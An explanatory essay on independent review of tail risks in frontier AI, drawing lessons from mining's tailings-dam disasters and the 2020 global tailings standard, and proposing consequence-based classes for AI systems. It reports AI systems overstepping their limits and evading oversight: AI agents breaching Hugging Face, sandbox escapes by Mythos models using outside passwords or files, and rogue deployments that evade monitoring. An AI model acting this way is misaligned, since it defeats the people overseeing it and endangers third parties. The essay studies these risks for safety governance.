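# Independent review of tail risks in frontier AI development

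## What independent review of tail risks is meant to do

In an independent review of tail risks, people outside a company's management examine the tail risks its work could create and hold the company to account for how it handles them. A tail risk is a harm with low probability and very high severity, such as an event that kills many people. The name comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution holds the outcomes that hardly ever occur. Dams, reactors and aircraft all carry tail risks. Many researchers argue that the products of frontier AI developers do too. These are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The catastrophes people in the field discuss most fall into three categories, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) takes from the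 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways.

### Two risks with the same average

Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition for frontier AI. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, the average toll per year over a very long run. Two risks with the same expected harm can require quite different treatment.

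A hypothetical chemical industry has two hazards. Falls from ladders kill ten workers a year, one at a time. A storage tank beside a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rupturing each year, and a rupture would kill 10,000 people. Both hazards have an expected harm of ten deaths a year (for the tank, 0.001 × 10,000 = 10).

People can learn from experience how dangerous the ladders are. If the plants buy worse ones and deaths rise to twenty a year, the managers, the union and the insurer will all see it within a year or two, and if somebody then fits handrails, they can watch the number fall. They cannot judge the tank this way, because ruptures are too rare. If the chance of a rupture is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. If the engineers were wrong and the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, ten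 times that of the ladders, but the chance of a clean decade is still about 90%. Managers of a good tank and managers of a bad one would therefore most likely have the same clean record, and the inspection budget would look equally wasteful to both.

Aviation regulators set limits even for very rare catastrophes. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Airlines can pool experience from thousands of similar aircraft. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and each new model differs from the last, so there is less experience to draw on and it goes out of date faster.

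### Why a developer's own judgement may fail

The people who build an AI model know the most about it, and letting them judge its safety would be by far the cheapest arrangement. But an accident can hurt people outside the company. Suppose a company owns a tank whose rupture would kill 10,000 people in a nearby town. Limited liability means the owners can lose no more than the company itself, so if they weigh only their own losses, they will spend too little on the tank's safety, even without any ill intent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they argue that outsiders bear the risks of these systems and have little ability to scrutinise the decisions behind them.

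Competition makes this worse because it rewards speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. According to Brundage and colleagues, safety teams inside companies are pressed to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early to keep the launch date. Good intentions may not be enough to escape this pressure. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not.

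The tank calculation suggests that a dozen model releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a company's methods work, but the company will tend to treat them as proof. Close-knit teams make this error worse. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together, until it becomes hard even to mention failure.

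Staff who do have doubts depend on the firm for their salary and their next reference. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a software company, by OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that the stated reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and told staff that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information.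 The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers' warning of a chilling effect has some merit either way, because most of their former colleagues cannot tell who is right either, and the company would need to hear bad news from those colleagues.

Outsiders are free of these pressures, but without access they know too little. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the purpose of giving evaluators access is to close that gap in understanding. Some evidence suggests that outside review helps. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. That is encouraging for faults that a test can expose, but a few years of results cannot show whether outside review lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

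### Three instruments

Consequence classification means sorting a facility or system by how bad its worst credible failure would be, whatever the estimated probability. The class determines how much scrutiny the facility or system should get. A tank whose rupture would endanger a nearby town goes into the top class, even if an engineer believes that a rupture is a one-in-a-million event. The classification ignores probability because it is the number that people know least about and can most easily talk themselves into lowering.

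In an external audit, an outside organisation examines whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. At the chemical plant, an auditor would read the inspection log and then check the valves themselves. For AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to things like model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of confidence it has to support.

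An independent review board is a standing group of experts outside management who examine safety decisions and report on them. The board judges whether management's decision is sound, given the evidence. An auditor can establish that a plant's valve works, while the board would judge whether management is right to run the plant at all with a town beside it.

Classification, audits and board review depend on one another. A system's class determines how deep its audit must go and which decisions must come before the board. The audit gives the board facts that management did not select, without which the board would have to rely on management's own account. The board can send the auditors back with new questions, or move a system into a higher class when their findings reveal a worse failure than anyone had considered. If no board receives the audit, the manager it criticises may ignore it.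 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, raised this worry about its own work in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warning that evaluations "may not amount to much" if outside findings carry little weight in real decisions.

### Who answers for what

Every risk needs an owner, whom Campos and colleagues define as the one person responsible for managing it. At an AI developer, this might be the executive who decides whether to deploy a new model. Safety teams and risk managers inside the company check the owner's work, and an internal audit department checks whether the whole arrangement functions. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes internal audit as the third line in the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, after the people who run the business and the risk specialists. Internal audit gives its assurance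 to the board of directors, which oversees senior management, so bad news can reach the board without passing through the managers it concerns. The paper also notes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

External auditors and review boards check both the owner of a risk and the internal checkers, but the owner remains responsible for it. If an executive could answer every question with "the auditors passed it", that executive would escape the duty that the arrangement exists to enforce.

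In AI, companies' own safety teams still do much of the testing. Where the board has a safety committee, it oversees how management acts on the results. The newest reviewers are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to internal systems or staff. METR, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, has gone furthest at Anthropic, where six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, a commercial firm owned by Accenture. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.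 The British and American government institutes also test models.

### Safety frameworks and internal deployment

Much of this checking compares a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have equivalents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish one.

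Campos and colleagues describe how such a policy should work. First, someone sets a risk tolerance, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Analysts then write out the steps that could lead to that harm and choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the policy requires safeguards of matching strength, which must also be measurable. If the safeguards fall short, development stops until they reach that strength.

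The other parts depend on the risk tolerance, but when Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025, no developer had explicitly set one. A developer that hasn't stated a tolerance can relax its thresholds as its models improve without breaking its own rules. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found that emerging safety practice in frontier AI often departed from established risk management.

Until recently, outside evaluators also had little view of what happened before release, because they often saw only the finished model, shortly before it became public. Such testing leaves out internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before public release. Apollo Research explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model with goals its developers did not intend might start running without permission inside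 the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before any release date. Apollo argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and has an interest in more of it, but researchers at GovAI, a research institute, also start from the premise that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

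For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined what the AI agents used inside these companies could do, whether they might attempt harm, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It focused on "rogue deployments", in which agents keep themselves running without human permission or knowledge. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to rise substantially within months. METR could not have reached either conclusion by testing only the companies' public products.

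### Who should hold the power

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should be able to require it. Some want companies to lead for now, under voluntary commitments. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while legislation proceeds, because laws take time and AI is moving very quickly. He also proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Voluntary work also lets people learn what a good assessment looks like before anyone writes it into law. OpenAI made roughly this case when critics complained that its assessors had much less access than it had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it replied that no standards for embedded evaluations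 existed yet and that it hoped to help establish them.

The weakness of voluntary review is that companies can stop taking part. In METR's pilot, any participant could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, before it approved the use of its private information. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

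Brundage and colleagues would have accredited private auditors do the reviews, under an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This overseer could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. The arrangement is attractive because companies would no longer assess their own work and the state would not have to supply all the expertise. The paper concedes that auditing could become box-ticking, and that it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, though auditors cannot create those incentives by themselves.

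The case for a public regulator rests on legitimacy. Campos and colleagues argue that because society bears the risk, regulators should in principle set the tolerable level through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. A company's greater expertise does not give it the legitimacy to make that decision. Brundage and colleagues are wary of relying entirely on governments for the skill and agility the job requires, and sceptics also cite the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. But Stigler's point hardly favours the alternatives, since an industry that can influence a public regulator would find it no harder to influence an auditor whose fees it pays.

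## How mining combined the three instruments after its dam disasters

By 2014 some mining companies had hazard classes, outside audits and expert review boards for their dams, but nothing required them to use all three together. Three dams failed between 2014 and 2019. In 2020 the industry, its investors and the United Nations responded with a standard that combines all three instruments.

### Tailings and the dams that hold them

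Mines grind ore to extract metal, and the waste left over is called tailings. Mines produce about 13 billion tons of tailings a year, according to *Greenwashing Mining's Biggest Environmental Challenge* (2026), a press release from the environmental group Earthworks, and most of it ends up behind dams.

Mining companies raise a tailings dam in stages, often over decades, as the waste piles up behind it, whereas a water dam is usually built to its full height at once. In the upstream method, which is the cheapest, each new stage rests partly on tailings that the mine deposited earlier. Those tailings may be loose and full of water. If something disturbs them, the grains can lose their grip on one another and the whole mass can flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction.

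A dam can stand for thirty years and then liquefy in seconds, so its owner can infer very little about its safety from a clean record, as with the storage tank beside the town. The dam must also hold after the mine has closed and stopped earning income.

### Mount Polley

On 4 August 2014 a dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia gave way and released about 25 million cubic metres of water and tailings into nearby lakes and creeks. Nobody died. The provincial government appointed three engineers to find the cause, with Norbert Morgenstern, a Canadian dam specialist, as chair.

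The panel found a layer of clay, left by an ancient glacial lake, under the part of the dam that failed. The designers had not realised that this clay would weaken as the dam above it grew heavier. The outer slope was also steeper than in the original design, and the panel concluded that the gentler slope would have prevented the failure. More visits from government inspectors would not have prevented it, because inspectors cannot see clay buried beneath a dam.

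The panel then considered the province's other dams and found that, if they kept failing at the past rate, British Columbia could expect two failures every ten years. Such dams stay up only if people plan, survey, build, monitor and regulate them without serious error, and the panel pointed out that people make mistakes at every stage. It recommended storing tailings more safely and setting up review boards of independent senior engineers.

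### Fundão, where a review board was already at work

Fundão, an iron-ore tailings dam in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, already had such a board. Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP, owned the dam. From 2009 it engaged a group of outside experts to review its dams and advise it, according to the investigators' website, which *Tragedia de Mariana* (Silva, 2016) reproduces.

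In *Município de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited*, an English High Court judgment on claims against BHP, O'Farrell (2025) traced the dam's history. The design relied on keeping two kinds of waste apart. Sand drains well and can bear a load, while the fine, clay-like waste called slimes holds water and is weak. A beach of sand 200 metres wide was supposed to keep the slimes away from the face of the dam, and drains underneath were supposed to keep the sand dry.

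Both safeguards had problems early on. In April 2009, months after the dam opened, water began carrying material out through its face, and engineers found that the builders had not finished part of a drain. Samarco sealed the drains at the base and laid a replacement higher up. In 2010 inspectors found cracks in the concrete tunnels that carried surface water out of the reservoir. Samarco rerouted water and slimes into the area meant for sand, which made the beach hard to maintain. In April 2011 its directors approved a 38.6% increase in production, which would increase the flow of tailings.

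By October 2012, calculations showed that one of the damaged tunnels could not support the tailings already above it. Samarco moved that part of the dam's crest back, eventually by 150 metres, so that it could keep raising the dam during repairs. Its only design for this "setback" was a preliminary sketch, and it did not consult the firm that had designed the dam. Samarco intended the setback to be temporary, but it was still there three years later. During 2013, water pooled or seeped out on that side of the dam four times, twice with cracks.

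By January 2014, almost a year after the engineering consultancy VOGBR had advised extra drainage, the replacement drain could no longer control the water. The review board knew this and noted in its eighth report that this side of the dam would need more drains, but Samarco continued to raise the dam.

The Fundão dam collapsed on 5 November 2015 and released more than 40 million cubic metres of tailings. They killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and travelled over 600 km to the Atlantic. Samarco and its shareholders commissioned an investigation, again chaired by Morgenstern. The panel tested each theory by asking why the tailings had flowed and why the failure began where and when it did. *Report on the Immediate Causes of the Failure of the Fundão Dam* (2016) traces the start of the collapse to the side where the crest had been set back, which placed it over slimes.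 As the dam rose, its weight squeezed the slimes sideways, which loosened the sand above them until the sand liquefied. Three small earthquakes that afternoon probably hastened a failure that was already close.

Dyson's *Samarco dam failure reasons released* reports that a BHP executive stressed at the time that the panel's purpose was to find causes and share them with the industry. The panel did not consider whether anyone could have foreseen the collapse, but the court did, and O'Farrell found that it was foreseeable. The Law Gazette quotes her as calling it imprudent to keep raising the dam without a proper written analysis of the setback's stability, given the seepage and cracks. *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that she also found Samarco could have averted the collapse by following the principles behind earlier reports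 and recommendations.

In *Município de Mariana v BHP*, O'Farrell (2026) confirmed that BHP was strictly liable for the damage as a polluter. BHP sought permission to appeal, arguing that the judge had failed to engage with its case. A further trial in 2027 and 2028 is due to deal with the outstanding issues, including the amount of damages (Fraser, 2026, *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*).

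Samarco's review board had relevant experts and years of access, and it correctly diagnosed at least part of the problem. But it had no power to stop the company from raising the dam again, and it advised the company rather than the village below.

### Brumadinho and the stability declaration

Vale's Dam I, at a mine near Brumadinho in the same state, failed at about 12:28 pm on 25 January 2019. Clear video of the collapse gave Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) unusually good evidence for their *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*. The face of the dam gave way within seconds. Vale had stopped adding tailings in 2016, and the monitoring instruments had given no clear warning. The tailings inside were wet, loose and brittle, so they lost most of their strength at once when they began to move. The flow killed 272 people, many of them mine workers, whose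 canteen and offices stood below the dam.

Brazil's mining regulator had placed Dam I in its top category for potential damage while rating the risk of failure as low. The law also required a regular declaration from outside engineers that the dam was stable, and TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, signed one in 2018.

The declaration depended on the factor of safety, which is the strength of a slope divided by the load acting to bring it down. A slope with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing, and one with a factor of 1.3 has 30% more strength than it needs. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case where wet tailings come under load too quickly for the water to drain. In 2017, experts convened by Vale had recommended a minimum of 1.3 for that case.

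Another engineering firm, Tractebel, declined to certify the dam in 2018, and Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD. In an internal email that May, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers wrote that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3 and that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign if it did. He knew that a refusal would shut down the mine, and he expected Vale to press for a signature. Prosecutors later alleged that TÜV SÜD signed to protect its other business with Vale. TÜV SÜD has maintained that its declarations met the legal requirements and that it is not legally responsible for the collapse.

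In January 2020 state prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with public authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022 for misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and Vale settled the following year for $55.9 million.

Existing science was enough to identify the problem with Dam I. Its auditor had calculated the low safety margin, but the client could still obtain a sign-off.

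### What the 2020 standard requires

After Brumadinho, investors led by the Church of England's pension fund and Swedish public pension funds called for a global standard. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, developed it with the UN Environment Programme and the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. They launched the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* in August 2020. It has 77 auditable requirements (Global Tailings Review, *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*).

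A company first works out how its dam could credibly fail and what the flow would reach. It then puts the dam into one of five classes and builds it to withstand a flood and an earthquake whose rarity is set by that class. The last column of the table gives the chance of a flood worse than the design flood within 50 years.

| Class | People at risk | Potential deaths | Economic loss | Yearly chance of the design flood or earthquake | Chance of a worse flood in 50 years |
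|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | None expected | Under $1 million | 1 in 200 | 22% |
| Significant | 1–10 | Unspecified | Under $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| High | 10–100 | 1–10 | Under $100 million | 1 in 2,475 | 2% |
| Very High | 100–1,000 | 10–100 | Under $1 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1% |
| Extreme | Over 1,000 | Over 100 | Over $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

A dam takes the highest class it reaches in any column. It is therefore Extreme if it could do $2 billion of damage or destroy critical habitat beyond repair, even if it threatens nobody's life. After closure, every dam must withstand the 1-in-10,000 event, whatever its class, because it will stand indefinitely.

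These design loads would probably not have saved any of the three dams, since none failed in a flood or earthquake beyond its design. Other requirements address the causes more directly. If a dam could fail suddenly, as Dam I did, its engineers must design conservatively against that failure, whatever might trigger it. A company must also have its engineer report periodically on how all the changes since the original design have together altered the risk. At Fundão, such a report would have had to cover the replacement drain, the slimes in the sand area and the setback.

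Dams in the top two classes must have an independent review board from planning to closure. For the other classes, the company may use a single senior reviewer with at least 15 years' experience and no direct involvement in the dam's design or operation. A separate team must carry out a full safety review, covering management as well as engineering, at least every five years for the top two classes and every ten years for the rest. No contractor may do two of these reviews in a row on the same dam, which reduces the incentive to please the client in order to be rehired.

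One or more executives who answer directly to the chief executive are accountable for the safety of the dams. They remain accountable even if they delegate the work, and they must be in regular contact with the board. Their bonuses or performance reviews must depend partly on public safety. Staff and contractors need a confidential way to report concerns, and the company may not retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith.

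Each year the company must publish each existing dam's class, a summary of its risks, the material findings of its safety reviews, and the dates of its last and next independent reviews. If someone with an interest in the dam asks for further safety information and the company refuses, it must explain why.

The review board can recommend more frequent safety reviews if a dam is behaving unexpectedly, but it still reports to the accountable executive, whose decisions it has to judge. The company also chooses its safety reviewers. The rule that the same firm can't do consecutive reviews would not have stopped Vale from replacing a firm that refused to sign a declaration that its dam was stable.

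### Whether there are enough experts

An early draft of the standard would have classed every dam as Extreme by default. Bjelkevik (2020), in comments for Sweden's committee on large dams, warned that the world did not have enough specialists to fill the review panels and engineering posts this would require. She feared that the available experts would lose focus on the dams that mattered most. ICMM (2020) wanted the standard to refer to existing classification systems, and complained that parts of the draft prescribed methods when they should have specified only the outcomes companies must achieve.

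The final text drops the default and lets a company build to the class that fits current conditions downstream, provided that it could still upgrade the dam to Extreme later. The company must check the class at least every five years. If the class rises because more people have moved in below the dam, the company has three years to finish the upgrade. If upgrading an existing dam is not viable, the company must instead reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Even so, in *A global, standard approach to tailings, finally!*, Adams (2020) noted that owners of some existing dams in the top classes would need new studies of the 1-in-10,000 storm.

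Requiring boards only for dams in the highest classes saved a lot of expert time. Investors counted 238 such dams among ICMM members, which have 836 facilities in all. If every facility had needed a board, members would have needed roughly three and a half times as many boards, though the two counts come from different years.

The shortage of expert reviewers is a good reason to train more and to send those available first to the dams whose failure would kill the most people. It does not justify putting a dangerous dam in a lower class, because the shortage does not reduce the danger to people downstream.

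Campaigners think the final version is too lenient. MiningWatch Canada's *Global tailings scorecard* compares it with guidelines that many scientists and community groups support. Those guidelines would apply the strictest design rules to any dam that could kill even one person, and would ban upstream dams and dams close to communities. The scorecard is slightly unfair in claiming that the standard reserves its strictest rules for dams that could kill at least 100 people, since a dam can also reach the top class because of the economic losses, the habitat damage or the number of people at risk. But its main criticism holds, because a dam that could kill 50 people may only have to withstand a 1-in-5,000-year flood while it operates.

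### Disclosure and compensation

A company can meet the disclosure rules by publishing summaries it writes itself. Someone living below a dam can learn its class and the main findings of its last safety review, but has no automatic right to read the review. The standard's preamble says the rules support public accountability while protecting companies from having to publish confidential commercial information. That protection is reasonable for contracts and ore grades, but much harder to defend for a calculated factor of safety, which was the number people below Dam I most needed to know.

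The standard requires even less on compensation. Each year a company must confirm that it can afford to close the dam and restore the site, but it does not have to show that it could pay the victims of a collapse. O'Farrell put the cost of repair and compensation at Fundão above $30 billion. According to the preamble, some issues are hard to turn into auditable rules for companies and are better left to governments. Compensation seems to be one of them, since a private standard cannot force an insolvent company to pay. But leaving it to governments does not help people who live below a dam in a country with weak laws.

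### Conformance and the companies outside

ICMM's members promised to meet the standard at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025. They missed the second deadline at 33% of their 836 facilities, which were only in partial conformance. Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025), which took its figures from the members' own disclosures, put full conformance at 67% overall and 62% in Africa.

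These figures come from the companies' self-assessments. Modern Mining (2026) noted that the facilities claiming full conformance still needed an independent audit from the Global Tailings Management Institute. According to UNEP, the institute launched in January 2025 and is to arrange audits by qualified outside assessors and certify facilities. It has since hired its first chief executive, Ed Toms, and assigned a technical committee to develop audit protocols and accreditation, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. In April 2026, Engineering News still expected independent assurance to begin "soon" (*GISTM gaining traction*). By then, mining had gone more than five years with a common standard but no working certification system.

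Many mining companies are also beyond ICMM's reach. In an undated statement, the Church of England said that companies committed to the standard made up about 52% of the market value of all listed miners, and that 126 smaller companies had yet to confirm that they would adopt it. Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* puts the number of mining and metals facilities worldwide at more than 15,000. Not all of these have tailings dams, but the 836 tailings facilities owned by ICMM members are clearly a small share of the world's total.

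Investors can pressure a listed company by threatening to sell its shares, but they can't do this with an unlisted one, as a dam collapse in South Africa illustrated. On 13 August 2026 a dam near Brits burst, sweeping away vehicles and cutting power lines. It stood on land belonging to Samancor, a chrome producer, but was reportedly operated by an unlisted company, One Chrome (allAfrica, *Mining Sludge Surge Triggers Power Cuts and Contamination Fears*, 2026). Stoddard's *Slimes dam collapse raises safety and transparency issues anew* (2026) reported that the dam was unregistered and had shown signs of trouble.

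Nobody died in the spill, and Samancor's chief executive accepted full responsibility for the clean-up and the investigation, according to Pebe's *SAMANCOR promises to clean-up after tailings dam burst* (2026). But a guest author in Earthworks' *Another Tailings Disaster in South Africa* (2026) called the silence after the spill a failure of accountability. A dam missing from the official register would probably not get a class, a board or an audit under any standard.

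### Whether the dams are safer

Dams have continued to fail. Modern Mining's *Tailings 2025* (2026) reports several failures in 2025, including a significant one in Zambia, and concludes that companies are implementing the standard too slowly to keep up with the risk. In January 2026 heavy rain sent waste from two Vale mines in Minas Gerais into local rivers, though no tailings dam collapsed.

Brazil has also banned the upstream method and begun to dismantle its existing upstream dams. In the main mining district of Minas Gerais, the number of registered dams fell from 227 to 213 in the year to January 2026, but the volume of tailings behind them grew by 9 million cubic metres. Estado de Minas' *Aumento de rejeitos preocupa, mesmo com menos barragens e diques fantasmas* (2026) compares this increase to a dam the size of the one at Brumadinho. Companies are enlarging some of the remaining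 dams because this is still cheaper than safer storage, even where people live so close below that they would have to save themselves if the dam failed. Much of the danger therefore seems to have moved to the remaining dams, despite the drop in their number.

None of this shows whether the standard works. Suppose that each of the 836 facilities had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each year. ICMM's members would then expect about four failures in five years. If the standard halved the risk, they would expect about two. But even if it had no effect, they would have roughly a 1 in 5 chance of seeing two or fewer. Comparing members with other companies would not help much either, because members tend to be larger and richer, and their dams might well have been safer without the standard.

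A third of the facilities reported only partial conformance after the deadline, so companies are at least willing to admit falling short. The figures don't show how many of the other two-thirds would pass an audit. Audits could reveal much sooner than failure statistics whether a dam's drains work and whether its managers acted on the last board report. Until the institute publishes its audits, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies say about both.

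## Classifying AI systems by their worst credible outcome

Reviewers have to decide exactly what they are classifying before they ask how badly it could fail. The same AI model may write code for a bank, tutor a teenager and probe its own developer's network for weaknesses, and a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) could run it anywhere. A tailings dam is easier to class because engineers can trace the flow downhill on a map and count the people in its path.

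### The procedure

The unit of classification could be a model, a training run, an internal deployment or a whole company. Commercial products make a poor unit because two products can share the same model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards fail, a Fable user in effect has Mythos, so the two products belong in the same class.

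Classifying a training run lets reviewers act before the model exists. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommends a provisional rating based on the computing power, data and design the developer plans to use. Protection against theft then starts when training begins. An internal deployment needs its own class because staff may give a model access to code and passwords that no customer would give it.

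Some dangers show up only when a company is assessed as a whole. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI helps to double the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026 it said, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet this threshold. The next day it said in a stock-market filing that the company had met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

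Analysts then list the ways the unit could cause severe harm. They can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how the model might help cause it. They can also start from the model's abilities and ask what harm they could lead to. The best analyses usually do both, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

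A scenario is credible if analysts can write out every step from the system to the harm and have no good evidence that any step is impossible. Judgments about probability can still affect the classification, because anyone who wants a lower class can call an awkward scenario far-fetched. Analysts should therefore drop a scenario only if they can name the step that cannot happen, and they should record what they dropped and why. The list will still have gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

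For each scenario, analysts estimate the harm assuming the safeguards fail. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which developers test a model. If analysts assumed the safeguards worked, a developer could use them to get a lower class, and reviewers would then not inspect those safeguards because the class was lower. Safeguards matter a great deal in the later decision on whether the system may run.

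Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could only solve by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This large improvement should count when Anthropic decides how to use the model, but it doesn't change the model's class, which depends on what the model could do after escaping.

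The worst credible scenario then determines the system's class. In the illustrative scale below, the line between Classes 2 and 3 comes from California law. The line for Class 4 roughly follows the UK's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. A system goes into the highest class it reaches by either measure.

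| Class | Deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Damage in one incident | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Under $100 million | The developer's own tests |
| 2 | Up to 50 | $100 million to $1 billion | Outside tests before release |
| 3 | 51 to 1,000 | $1 billion to $10 billion | External audit and board review before internal deployment |
| 4 | Over 1,000 | Over $10 billion | The same, plus board review before training and embedded assessors throughout |

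The developer has to set the duties before it knows which of its systems they will apply to. Some duties can be simple, such as a waiting period. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and to let regulators block either.

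Last, the developer writes down which events will prompt it to review the classification. Caputo and colleagues list several, including unexpectedly strong results partway through training, new software that extends what a finished model can do, a new way to bypass its safeguards, and the appearance of a skilled malicious group. New permissions and near misses belong on the list too. Several of these can increase the danger even if the model doesn't change.

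### Multiplying probability by severity

Many industries use a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Caputo and colleagues propose building AI risk tiers this way where the risks can be quantified, with labels such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In one of their examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. A developer could then compare safeguards by how much risk each one removes and what it costs, which isn't possible with a scale based on severity alone.

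Using probability to set tiers requires someone to estimate it. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call AI risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that strict limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer to each tier, larger where measurement is poor or the stakes are high. Where estimates are too uncertain, they would set tiers by scenario, which comes close to classifying systems by consequence.

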